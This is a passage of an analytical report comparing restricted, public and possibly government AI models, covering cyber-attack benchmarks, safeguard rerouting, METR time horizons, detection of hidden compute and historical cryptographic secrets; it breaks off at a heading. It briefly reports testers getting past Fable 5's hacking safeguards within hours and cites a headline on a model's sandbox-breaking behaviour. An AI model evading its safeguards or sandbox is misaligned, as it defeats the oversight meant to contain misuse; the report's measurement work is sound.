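Anthropic's own tests are consistent with this pattern. The table combines results from the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, the technical report published with the model in June, and the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September. In the first test, OSS-Fuzz, a model searches about 830 entry points in open-source software for unknown flaws and tries to exploit what it finds. In the second, it makes 250 attempts to turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed.

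| Model | Who can use it | OSS-Fuzz: caused a crash | OSS-Fuzz: took full control | Firefox: working attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | Anyone | 61.5% | 0 targets | 8.8% |
| Mythos Preview | Selected partners | 76.7% | 12 targets | 70.8% |
| Mythos 5 | Selected partners | 80.0% | 13 targets | 88.4% |
| Opus 5 | Anyone | 79.4% | 4 targets | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Vetted users | 78.7% | 17 targets | 98.0% |

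By the time Opus 5 came out in July, the public had a model that could find flaws about as well as the restricted ones but was still well behind them at exploiting those flaws.

The size of the gap also depends on which step of an attack is tested. In a separate experiment, Anthropic gave its models 18 Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched and asked for an input that would trigger each one. Mythos Preview triggered 14 and Opus 4.8 triggered 11, a much smaller gap than in building a full attack.

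The measured gap also depends on who does the testing. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Anthropic's figures give Mythos Preview 2.2 times as many points as GPT-5.5. CAISI's figures for the same two models give a ratio of only 1.4. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the benchmark's developers checked the results. The models ran on the benchmark's standard software, which may suit GPT-5.5 less well than OpenAI's own tools do.

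Some of the gap may be due to differences in spending. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5, run through OpenAI's Codex software, cost about $25 per attempt on ExploitBench, roughly a twelfth as much as Mythos. The publication suggested that OpenAI could catch up by spending more on computing.

### Two versions under one name

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that the model solved 73% of its expert-level hacking tasks. In "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

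UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a copy of the model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this copy finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had finished before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as often as the first copy of Mythos Preview.

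Epoch AI found that the early copy of Mythos was very close to GPT-5.5, while the copy that partners received was much stronger. This probably explains why some people thought in the spring that GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos. An outsider could have read an accurate test report and still underestimated Mythos, because the report described an older copy.

Small differences on these tests mean little, though. If two models each had a 45% chance of finishing the attack, their success counts over ten attempts each would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The average number of steps completed is better evidence because it also uses information from the failed attempts.

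Mythos 5 also finished The Last Ones six times in ten, according to the June system card, but didn't finish Cooling Tower. UK AISI added a network called "Doing Life" with some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model had finished it by June, and the best attempt reached step 21 of 23.

Opus 5, a model on general sale, finished The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts in July, 108 days after partners got Mythos Preview. *It was in the system card*, by onyxdigital, quotes UK AISI's judgement that Opus 5 performed comparably to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On this one test, then, Mythos Preview's lead over public models lasted about three and a half months, close to the four months implied by Epoch AI's index. On the Firefox test, Opus 5 was still behind Mythos Preview.

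### What a public tester measures

Comparing Mythos 5 with Fable 5 isolates the effect of safeguards, because they have the same weights. In Fable, a probe scans the model's internal activity for signs of hacking and passes suspicious conversations to a second model. That model helps determine whether Opus 4.8 should take over.

A public tester's result is therefore a mixture. If the safeguards reroute a share f of the attempts, the strong model would score M and the weaker one W, the tester sees roughly

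(1 − f) × M + f × W.

On ordinary programming, f is close to zero. Anthropic reported scores of 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 80% for Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software projects. Both scored 85% on a test of computer use.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks done by typing commands, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. The safeguards switched 20.9% of Fable's attempts to Opus 4.8, which scores 82.7% on the whole test by itself. The formula predicts 86.9% for a simple mixture of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, somewhat higher than Fable's score. The switched tasks may have been harder than average, or Opus 4.8 may have struggled to take over work another model had begun. Chance could also account for some of the shortfall.

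On hacking tasks, the mixture is almost entirely the weaker model. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5's hacking performance was "nearly identical" to Opus 4.8's and didn't report separate scores. On the Firefox test, a public tester would presumably have measured about 9%, even though the underlying model could reach 88%.

That difference then grew. In September Anthropic still used Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 had reached 98% on the Firefox test. Fable 5.2 had the same fallback for hacking in November. Until the fallback changes, public tests of Fable will show almost no progress in hacking, however much the underlying model improves.

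People have already mistaken rerouting for a weaker model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned to the market in July, many users were convinced it had got worse. An outside benchmarking firm took a day to show that the model was unchanged and that the safeguards were rerouting the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. For the 5.1 models, Anthropic itself published the effect of rerouting. Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, on tasks that paddo says involved no hacking.

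These side effects seem to be shrinking. Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Safeguards can also fail, which gives some outsiders part of the restricted ability. UK AISI's testers got Fable 5 to answer single questions about hacking within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to work through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one.

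Anthropic's November results suggest that safeguards now account for most of the hacking gap between restricted and public models. The company tested Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, with its safeguards off.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5, safeguards off | Mythos 5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-step hacking (CyScenarioBench) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Rediscovering known flaws | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
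| Protein design | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

On all three tests, the public model without its safeguards beat the model that Anthropic had restricted in September. The public model's customers can't use all of that ability, but government testers often can, because developers frequently give CAISI copies without safeguards, according to NIST. OpenAI's specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, scored 61% on CyScenarioBench, but that figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's because the two companies' scores come from different tasks.

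### Turning a gap into months

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It times skilled people on each task, then estimates the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. A model with a time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that this length had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. UK AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data since late 2024, using an 80% success rate, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. AISI's estimate for its own hacking tasks fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The four-month rate assumed in the earlier arithmetic is therefore realistic, and the eight-month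 rate now looks too slow.

To turn a gap in task length into months, multiply the doubling time by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two lengths. When Mythos Preview was announced, the leading model on METR's measure was Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, predicted about 16 hours for Mythos from its other scores. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, the lead is

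4.2 × log₂(16 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.7 months.

This lead is shorter than Epoch AI's four months, partly because it covers software work in general, not just hacking. METR later measured an early version of Mythos Preview and, on the same day, added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. If the model's true time horizon was 24 hours, the lead was 4.2 months, and if it was 48 hours, the lead was 8.4 months. METR can't distinguish well between these possibilities with its tasks.

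UK AISI's longest hacking tasks have the same problem. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt. On these tasks alone, the two models look almost equally good. A test that is too easy can hide a restricted model's lead even if the testers publish every result.

METR's chart also has gaps. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, usually takes at least one or two weeks to measure it, and skips some models. In May it had no figure for GPT-5.5. Readers who take the chart's highest point as the best AI in existence will therefore tend to underestimate the most capable models that companies have internally, and METR warns against reading the chart as a complete record.

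### Companies advertise what they haven't released

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI*, by Mowshowitz, reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

Outsiders couldn't use OpenAI's model, but they could read its proofs. A mathematician who thought AI was still far from research-level work could learn otherwise by reading them. The number of problems attempted also matters, because a company that published only its successes could make a model that rarely succeeds look reliable.

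Anthropic did something similar when it launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It reported that in pre-release testing the models had solved two open problems in black hole physics and, in 30 hours, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (rewrote it so that a computer can check every step). Anthropic published these results on the day of release, so the public learned about the new model from them but had no advance warning of it.

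Companies have good reasons to publish impressive results, which attract customers, staff and investors. This makes it less likely that a developer could have a much stronger general model for long without outsiders seeing some sign of it. But companies choose which results to publish. In the same autumn that OpenAI published its mathematical results, it and Anthropic kept quiet about the weaknesses they had found in encryption, which are also mathematical results. Published results show only the minimum that an internal model can do and are a poor guide to its most dangerous abilities.

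### What a secret hacking test can and can't show

The NSA's classified benchmark covers only hacking, and hacking ability is a poor guide to overall capability. For example, on the index that Anthropic builds from many benchmarks, Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5 159.5, a difference well within the margin of error. But on the Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Someone who saw only the hacking results would think Mythos 5 was much more capable overall.

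An unreleased model could be the best in the world at mathematics or AI research and still fall below the NSA's threshold for hacking ability. Officials who took "not covered" to mean "not at the frontier" would underestimate that model, even though they knew more about its hacking than anyone outside.

A high hacking score is evidence of some other strengths. Breaking into a network requires a model to write code, use tools and carry out a long plan, and the length of the tasks models can do has grown at similar rates in hacking and software. An official could reasonably infer that a model with an excellent score is also a good programmer. The score would be much weaker evidence of the model's ability in biology, persuasion or scientific judgement.

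A classified test could be better than the public ones within its own field. Developers can't train on secret questions, and the NSA could include defended networks or flaws known only to the government. Defended networks would help because, in UK AISI's tests, models that can cross an undefended network get stuck when testers add even basic defences.

Outsiders would learn little about how capable a model is even if officials announced that it had passed the threshold. If the pass mark were 60 out of 100, models scoring 61 and 95 would get the same label, and someone who didn't know the pass mark couldn't work out either score.

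### The larger gap

The published data show a larger gap between developers and everyone else than between governments and the public. On general ability, restricted models have had little or no lead. In September, Anthropic scored Mythos 5.1 at 162.0 on its index, barely above Opus 5, and released the same model to the public as Fable 5.1 that day. In the later edition of the index that METR reported, the public Opus 5.5 was two points ahead of Mythos 5.1, while Anthropic's unreleased Model 4 was about four points ahead of Opus 5.5. (Anthropic recalculates the index regularly, so scores from different editions aren't comparable.)

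Anthropic's August risk report described two internal models, Model 1 and Model 2, that the company has no plans to release publicly. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten working days before its release and concluded that it was probably more capable than the public models of the time.

A government that gets its models from a developer can match that developer's best model but can't surpass it unless it improves its copy. Government access comes closest to the developer's own in hacking, where an agency with Mythos 5.2 has the same unguarded model as Anthropic's staff, at least until Anthropic trains a better one. Nobody seems to have published a score for a model that only a government has, so these comparisons can't rule out that such a model exists.

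## Could a government be hiding a better model? Evidence from chips, power, money and staff

An intelligence agency that secretly trained a model well beyond anything the companies have would still need chips, electricity, money and skilled people. These are harder to hide than a test score, and they are the best public evidence on whether an agency has done this.

### The claim and who makes it

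The argument that a government could be hiding a better model rests on the advantages its agencies have over companies. The NSA can intercept data that no company could lawfully buy, and it may be able to read the unpublished work of foreign AI companies. Its detailed budget is secret. The Record's *The NSA's research chief on emerging tech* describes the agency's Research Directorate as the largest research and development organisation in the American clandestine community. If a team there had found a much better way to train models, it could have built on it for years without publishing anything.

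The people who make the claim publicly are mostly anonymous and argue from precedent. Three users who discussed it on the forum site Lemmy offered no evidence about AI. One, yokonzo, pointed out that the internet began as a military network and that the armed forces were far ahead in radio and lidar. Another mentioned two spare advanced space telescopes that an American spy agency gave to NASA. A third replied that the science behind such technology comes from universities.

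American agencies were early users of generative AI in one documented case that could look like evidence of a hidden government lead, but outsiders already knew about the technology. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, an American operation against fentanyl trafficking called Sable Spear used generative AI to write evidence summaries, Fortune (2024) reported. The operation found twice as many suspicious companies as human analysts working alone. A Silicon Valley firm ran the system on unclassified data, and OpenAI had already announced GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs, in February 2019.

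People often confuse rumours about companies with evidence about governments. In November 2023 Reuters reported that some OpenAI staff had warned the company's board about a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems, and online speculation soon went much further. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry, and the company released o1, a model from that line of work, in September 2024. So OpenAI probably kept an important advance to itself for at least ten months, but no government had trained the model.

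### What a frontier model takes

Epoch AI estimates the size of the largest AI data centres and gives their computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. The table compares some of these sites with two American government facilities. The cost of the Omaha site comes from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*.

| Facility | Power | H100-equivalents | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
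| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | — |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | — |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | — |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | $9.0 billion |
| El Capitan, California (Energy Department) | About 30 MW | About 44,000 | About $600 million |
| Utah Data Center (NSA) | 65 MW | Unknown | About $1.5 billion |

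El Capitan, which runs nuclear weapons simulations, became the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024, but Colossus 2 has about 25 times as much computing power. El Capitan's figure in the table is converted from its chips' peak speed in the arithmetic that AI training uses.

Training time shows what that difference means. Outside estimates put the training of Grok 4, a leading model from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If each H100-equivalent does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak, El Capitan would need

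5 × 10^26 ÷ (44,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 2.8 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 11 months. Colossus 2 could do it in 13 days. The Energy Department could therefore have matched a model from the summer of 2025 by giving up all its weapons simulations for most of a year. It would also have needed a good deal of computing for the experiments that come before a final training run.

Money is a looser constraint. TechSpot reported that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had cost $18 billion for 691 MW. At the cost per megawatt of Prometheus or Omaha, a site the size of Colossus 2 would cost between $25 billion and $36 billion. The whole American intelligence budget was $106.3 billion in 2024, up from $99.6 billion the year before. A secret site of that size would have used up several years of such increases, unless the money came from other programmes or the Pentagon's separate classified budget. The Pentagon's best-known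 AI contracts, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, were worth at most $200 million each, which together is about 9% of the cost of the Omaha site.

The government's share of computing is growing, though. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which would have the computing power of more than 200,000 H100s. A month later Amazon said it would spend up to $50 billion on data centres for US government customers, including for secret and top-secret work, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. Once those centres are running, an agency could have enough computing power for a frontier model in publicly known buildings.

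Better algorithms could make up for fewer chips. Suppose an agency has 50,000 hidden H100-equivalents and a company can put a million into one model. The agency would need training methods 20 times as efficient to match the company. If efficiency triples each year, roughly as published estimates suggest, the agency's researchers would have to be about 2.7 years ahead of the company's. That isn't impossible. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that AI research itself needs relatively few chips, so a small team could test ideas unseen. But companies have many more people and much more computing power to test such ideas.

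AI companies can also pay more. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just under $200,000 a year, while AI companies have offered a few researchers many millions. A contractor could get around the pay limit, but it would be hard to hide hundreds of well-known researchers leaving to join it. A project that recruited only unknown people would lack much of the experience it needed.

### How outsiders would notice

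According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI starts with news reports and satellite images, then checks building permits and company documents. Cooling equipment is especially useful for estimating power use, because nearly all the electricity chips draw turns into heat.

Large data centres are much easier to detect than small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can find most sites above 10 MW, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, if nobody has tried to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single test, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. A site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of cooling as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

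Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unexplained. This is a weak upper limit on the size of a hidden project, because Colossus 2 has about a million chips. A hidden project could be that large only if one owner had nearly all the unexplained chips.

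A military project might not need the grid. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 MW, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce.

A project could also scatter its chips among factories and other large users of electricity. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines this for the United States. A group of 2,000 chips draws 3.3 MW, and fewer than a thousand candidate sites use enough electricity for that to be under a fifth of their load. To hide 100,000 chips in groups of this size, a project would need 50 such sites. If there were 1,000 candidates, inspectors would need to visit about 57 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one group.

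But those inspectors would be enforcing a treaty. When an American agency hides something from the public, the people looking for it are journalists and researchers, who can't demand entry to a factory, let alone a military base. The agency could also rent part of a commercial data centre. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI has acknowledged that it may not know who uses a site even after a perfect analysis of the building, and that it misses many sites under 100 MW.

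Published estimates of detection therefore depend on who is searching. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project calculated that the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips by working together from chipmakers' customer records. The group expects a secret project with the other 1.5% to need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Both figures assume an agreement that also holds back everyone else's research, so a secret project today could use more outside ideas and move faster.

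Smuggling into China offers evidence of how many chips can go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025. Indictments and press investigations accounted for nearly 300,000. Outsiders therefore knew about the trade but couldn't estimate its size to within a factor of five or say where most of the chips had gone.

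*Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* argues that a huge new Chinese military site could house an AI data centre. The article concedes that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but says a covert project would hide any such evidence.

That is true, but how much the lack of evidence counts depends on how likely outsiders were to find some. Suppose someone gives a hidden project a 10% chance of existing and thinks outsiders would have noticed it with probability q. If nobody has noticed anything, the chance falls to

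0.1 × (1 − q) ÷ (1 − 0.1 × q).

It falls to about 2% if q is 80%, but only to about 8% if q is 20%. For a new site the size of Colossus 2, q is surely high. For a few thousand chips in an existing government building, q is close to zero, but a cluster that small couldn't train a model far better than the companies' models without an extraordinary advance in methods.

### What insiders say and do

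Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA officer, has written that the government "cannot replicate" this technology. In his half of Nguyen and Horowitz, he says that companies built both the data centres and the models, and that the government, "unable to outbuild the frontier", tries to influence the companies through contracts instead.

Nguyen led the adoption of AI across agencies, so he would probably have known if the NSA had a much better general model for its analysts to use. He might not have known about a small project that only a few dozen people were cleared for, and he couldn't have revealed it even if he had. He also writes that the government has lost control of the core technology "even where it remains ahead", which allows for an advantage somewhere, but he doesn't specify where.

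Other people close to government write as if no such project exists. *Spy vs. AI* urges the intelligence agencies to use America's private sector, particularly for large language models. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) recounts that a commission that advises Congress on China formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. The commission's members presumably didn't believe one was already under way, though they might not have been told if it was.

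The NSA's behavior is better evidence because it's hard to fake. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using Mythos Preview during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. That was embarrassing, and the agency had little reason to accept the embarrassment if it had a much better model. Senator Mark Warner said that the NSA's director had briefed him on Mythos, which reportedly broke into "almost all" of the agency's classified systems within hours in a controlled test (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems*). The account is second-hand, but if it's accurate, an agency with a stronger hacking model would presumably have already found and fixed those weaknesses.

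Forecasters think a government-led project is possible in future but expect companies to do most of the work. For *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts who would build the first AI that makes AI research ten times faster, assuming it appears in the United States by 2035. On average, they gave a 34% chance to a project that the government controls and whose model it acquires, with an interval of 11% to 61%. Only 4 of those 34 percentage points were for a government laboratory building the system itself. The rest involved companies, through consortia, contracts, nationalisation or legal compulsion. Participants cited tight budgets and a lack of expertise inside government.

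### Advantages that would leave no such trace

An agency could have better AI than the public without a secret supercomputer, a new power plant or a large new staff. It could use a company's unreleased model, train a commercial model further on secret data, or build better tools around a well-known model.

A borrowed model can't be better than its developer's best model. The dated cases suggest leads of weeks, or a little over a month. Kokotajlo guesses that companies' own leads are three to nine months, which gives a rough maximum. A short lead seems more likely for most models, since officials have asked companies to submit them close to release. An agency could be further ahead if a company trusted it with internal models.

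Further training on secret data would be very hard to detect. A cluster of 2,000 H100s could do 1% of the computation used to train Grok 4 in about ten weeks. The agency would need a copy of the model, either from a cooperative company or by downloading an open one, which might start out months behind. The result could be much better at a specialised task, such as reading intercepted messages in a rare language, but would probably gain little in general ability. Anthropic claimed specialised gains of this kind for Claude Gov. Hacking may be the exception, because a model can practise on test networks and get immediate feedback on whether an attack worked. A gain in hacking as large as Mythos Preview's four-month lead over GPT-5.5 seems conceivable, though nobody has published a measurement.

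Better tools can make a large difference without changing the model. Fortune (2026) describes systems in which a commercial model looks up answers in a walled-off library of classified reports. An analyst who asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf could get an answer that the public version can't give. The Pentagon official who could do four hours' work in 20 minutes at home shows how much tools can matter, although in that case the public had the better tools. An outsider who didn't know about an agency's tools might badly underestimate what its analysts could do.

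These advantages can also add up. An agency that got a model two months early and gained another four months' worth of hacking skill from extra training would be six months ahead of the public at hacking. If hacking skill doubles every four months, the agency's model would be about 2.8 times as skilled as the public's, and satellite images and electricity records would show nothing unusual.

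## Earlier secrets: codebreaking, missiles and the atomic bomb

Outsiders can't yet check what agencies do with their copies of AI models, but many older secrets have come out, so we can compare what outsiders believed at the time with what the secret holders had. Codebreaking is the closest precedent because it involves some of the same agencies and, like AI research, depends heavily on ideas.

### How far ahead the codebreakers were

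Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, and armed forces struggled to distribute enough keys. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ proved that a shared key was in principle unnecessary if the recipient took part in the encryption. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers and sends out only their product. The sender scrambles the message with the product, and unscrambling it requires the primes. This is essentially RSA, which three researchers at MIT published in 1977.

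The dates in the first three rows of the table come from Ellis's *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, and those in the last row come from Coppersmith's *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994).

| Idea | Known in secret | Published openly | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption without a shared secret key | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
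| A practical method using prime numbers | 20 November 1973 | 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Written up 10 August 1976, thought of earlier | November 1976 | At least 3 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years |

GCHQ wasn't ahead in everything. Ellis acknowledges that nobody there had anticipated a family of schemes that Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman presented in 1977, though the schemes turned out to be weak. *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a profile hosted by the US Defense Department, says that Whitfield Diffie and Hellman, who published the first and third ideas in the table, also introduced digital signatures. Ellis doesn't claim that GCHQ had digital signatures.

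GCHQ kept the secret long after it had lost its lead. It released Ellis's account in December 1997 (Schneier, 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*) and his original papers only in 2016 (Baker, 2016, *UK GCHQ finally declassifies Ellis papers on public key crypto*). For most of that time, the public knew what the technology could do and was wrong only about who had invented it.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for longer, and IBM helped to keep it secret. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) with technical advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977. Coppersmith, who was on the design team, writes that IBM already knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack on ciphers of this kind. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. The machine mixes the same key into both, so the key cancels out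 of the difference between them at the start of each round of scrambling. Some differences going into a round make particular differences coming out more likely. With enough pairs, the attacker can use these patterns to work out the key.

IBM strengthened DES against this attack. It published the cipher but not the reasons for its design, because it concluded after talks with the NSA that they would reveal the method. Many people took the silence to mean that DES had a trap door. Biham and Shamir (1990) published the method in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, and it broke an eight-round version of DES in minutes on a PC. The full cipher has 16 rounds, and their later attack on it was impractical because it needed about 1.6 × 10^14 chosen messages. Outsiders had therefore underestimated what IBM and the NSA knew about attacks, and those who suspected a trap door had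 also underestimated how well DES resisted this one.

The NSA's lead seems to have shrunk since. In 1993 the agency proposed a hash function, which reduces a file to a short fingerprint, and two years later it changed the design slightly without explanation. About a decade later, academics found an attack that worked on the original but not on the revision. In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, Koblitz and Menezes (2015) think the NSA probably found the attack first. They also write that, according to reports by journalists and experts, the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 contain no evidence that the NSA was ahead of outsiders at breaking RSA or its main rival, elliptic-curve cryptography. The leaked documents may not have included the most closely held work, but a smaller lead makes sense because far more people outside government were studying codes by then.

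### The elliptic-curve seeds

Snowden's documents showed that the NSA had put a backdoor in Dual EC DRBG, a standard method of generating random numbers for encryption. The standard included two points on a curve, and anyone who knew a secret relation between them could predict the output. Two Microsoft researchers had pointed out in 2007, six years before the leak, that such a backdoor was possible.

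Many people then grew suspicious of other curves that the NSA had supplied and NIST had published in 2000. Each has the form y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p), where b comes from putting a number called a seed through a hash function. The NSA never explained where the seeds came from. The hash function is impractical to reverse, so the agency couldn't have picked a weak curve and worked out a seed for it. It could have tried one seed after another until it found a weak curve, but only if it knew of a kind of weakness that nobody else did.

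Koblitz and Menezes thought this implausible. If one in 2^40 of the curves that look sound were secretly weak, the NSA could have found one by trying about 2^48 seeds, because only about one curve in 2^8 passes the ordinary checks. But then there would be about 2^209 weak curves of that size, and outsiders had studied such curves for 18 years without noticing any. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange later described a cleverer search that needed only 2^61 weak curves. Koblitz and Menezes accepted the criticism but doubted that the NSA had the computing power for that search in 1997.

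*Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) reports that the NSA's Jerry Solinas, who produced the seeds, told Bernstein in 2014 that he had made them from a humorous English sentence he could no longer remember. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) gives the sentence as something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in 2023. Later that year a cryptography engineer offered a $12,288 prize for finding the sentence (Valsorda, *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*).

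In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the sentence. The model solved it in under 30 minutes, according to *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026). The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, not from a sentence. The seed for the curve P-256, for instance, dates from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that he rewrote the procedure to check it.

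The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the others are missing. Valsorda allowed for this by supposing that the NSA could pick any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed. Two years contain about 2^26 seconds, so the agency would have had about 2^26 × 2^4 = 2^30 choices, or about a billion. If one suitable curve in 2^40 were weak, the chance of finding a weak one among them would be about one in a thousand. Bernstein and Lange's method needs about 2^70 tries, far more than the 2^30 available.

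This makes a deliberate backdoor very unlikely. The NSA could still know of some weakness in elliptic curves generally, but there was never good evidence that it does. Anthropic wrote that "most researchers trusted the curves already". Cook thinks suspicion of a backdoor held back adoption of the curves, while Koblitz and Menezes saw no noticeable fall in the use of elliptic-curve cryptography.

The NSA could have prevented most of the trouble by publishing a few lines of code in the 1990s. By 2014, even the man who made the seeds gave the wrong explanation.

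### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American officials badly overestimated the Soviet Union's secret missile capability. The Soviets tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, and in February 1959 their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that mass production was under way. American intelligence agencies then forecast how many launchers the Soviets would have. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection published by the CIA, Bird and Bird compare the forecasts of February 1960 with the true numbers.

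| Date | Actual launchers | Forecast by most agencies | Forecast by the Air Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The main forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Even the Army and Navy's later, much lower figure of 50, recorded in *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), was about 12 times too high. The United States was ahead by 1961, and probably by 1959.

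Bird and Bird blame the alarm on Soviet secrecy and bluff, thin evidence and self-interest. The Air Force, which would gain most from a large Soviet missile force, gave the highest estimates. Leaks to opposition politicians and the press then spread the alarm to the public. Milgrom's result that a buyer can infer what a silent salesman is hiding doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the salesman can't lie, whereas Khrushchev could lie about Soviet missiles.

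The United States had good evidence against the missile gap before it had satellite pictures. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, worked out that building a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Yet by April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected sites and confirmed only one, the known test range. The Air Force replied that the group had missed other sites, which was possible because American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union.

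The first successful spy satellite settled the argument. In August 1960 it brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 spy-plane flights together. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half the areas where missiles were most likely to be, and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force still put the number at about 50. The new forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125, and the true figure was 91.

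So the analysts' methods were sound enough once they had something to count. But they also had clearance to see every secret their government held, which is a reason to doubt that briefing members of Congress on a rival's hidden AI would be enough to make the members' estimates accurate.

### What Flerov noticed

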